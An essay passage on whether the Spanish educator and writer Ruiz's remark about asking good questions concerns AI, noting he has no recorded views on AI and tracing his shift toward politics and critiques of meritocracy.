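*Ethic*'s interview with Ruiz of 11 April 2025 was prompted by *Una mujer educada*, a novel full of conversations. According to the magazine's summary, it covered the art of conversation and the importance of knowing how to ask. Its headline, "the future will benefit those who know how to ask good questions", is the remark that sounds most like a comment on AI. By then people often said this about chatbots, which answer almost anything and so seem to leave the asking to humans. But neither the headline nor the summary mentions AI, so it would be wrong to quote the line as his view of the technology.

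The two readings would also call for different skills. Someone who questions a chatbot usually wants a useful answer, so a good question is one that gets it. Ruiz described conversation to his interviewer, Pedro Sánchez Felguera, as a moment that two people share. A good question in conversation may help the other person discover what they think, as Socrates tried to do, and it can succeed even if the person asking learns nothing useful.

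A search found no statements by Ruiz about AI, including chatbots in the classroom, the habit of handing one's thinking over to machines, the future of work, regulation, or the wider risks that worry AI researchers. He may well have discussed some of these topics on his weekly radio segment, which leaves few written traces. His warning about screens concerns the danger of living for an audience on social networks, which is a different problem from a student letting a chatbot write an essay.

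A Spanish parenting programme about AI mentions Ruiz only in passing, which could mislead anyone who searches for his name together with the subject. It was recorded before an audience at the Fundación Telefónica, and the podcast platform Spreaker carries a machine-translated transcript. The guests were María del Mar Sánchez, a specialist in educational technology at the University of Murcia, Juan David Rodríguez García, a secondary-school teacher who develops educational software, and Mónica de Miguel, a telecommunications engineer. The presenter recalls that Ruiz and Sánchez were guests together during the pandemic, on an episode about where education was heading. She says none of her podcasts had covered AI before this one, so that episode was not about AI either.

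His public work seems to have moved towards politics. His early complaint was about private unhappiness, and his 2025 talk still called happiness "an instrument of torture", but its title was about polarisation. An interview by Rubén Sánchez in El Plural on 22 November 2026 goes further, discussing how education can address people's disaffection with democracy. It names the interviewee as "Juan Carlos Ruiz", who is likely the same man, though this is unconfirmed. Its headline blames neoliberalism for slipping the idea of meritocracy past the public "con donosura", with a certain charm. Neither the headline nor the summary beneath it mentions AI.

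The denial of meritocracy is in tension with the headline in *Ethic*, since a future that favours people who ask good questions would reward a kind of merit. Both can be true if asking good questions is a real advantage but children do not get an equal chance to learn how. A child whose parents and teachers have time to talk will get more practice than one whose parents work nights. Schools would then have to teach questioning to everyone, as Ruiz has wanted since his earliest books, but for a more political reason than each pupil's happiness.
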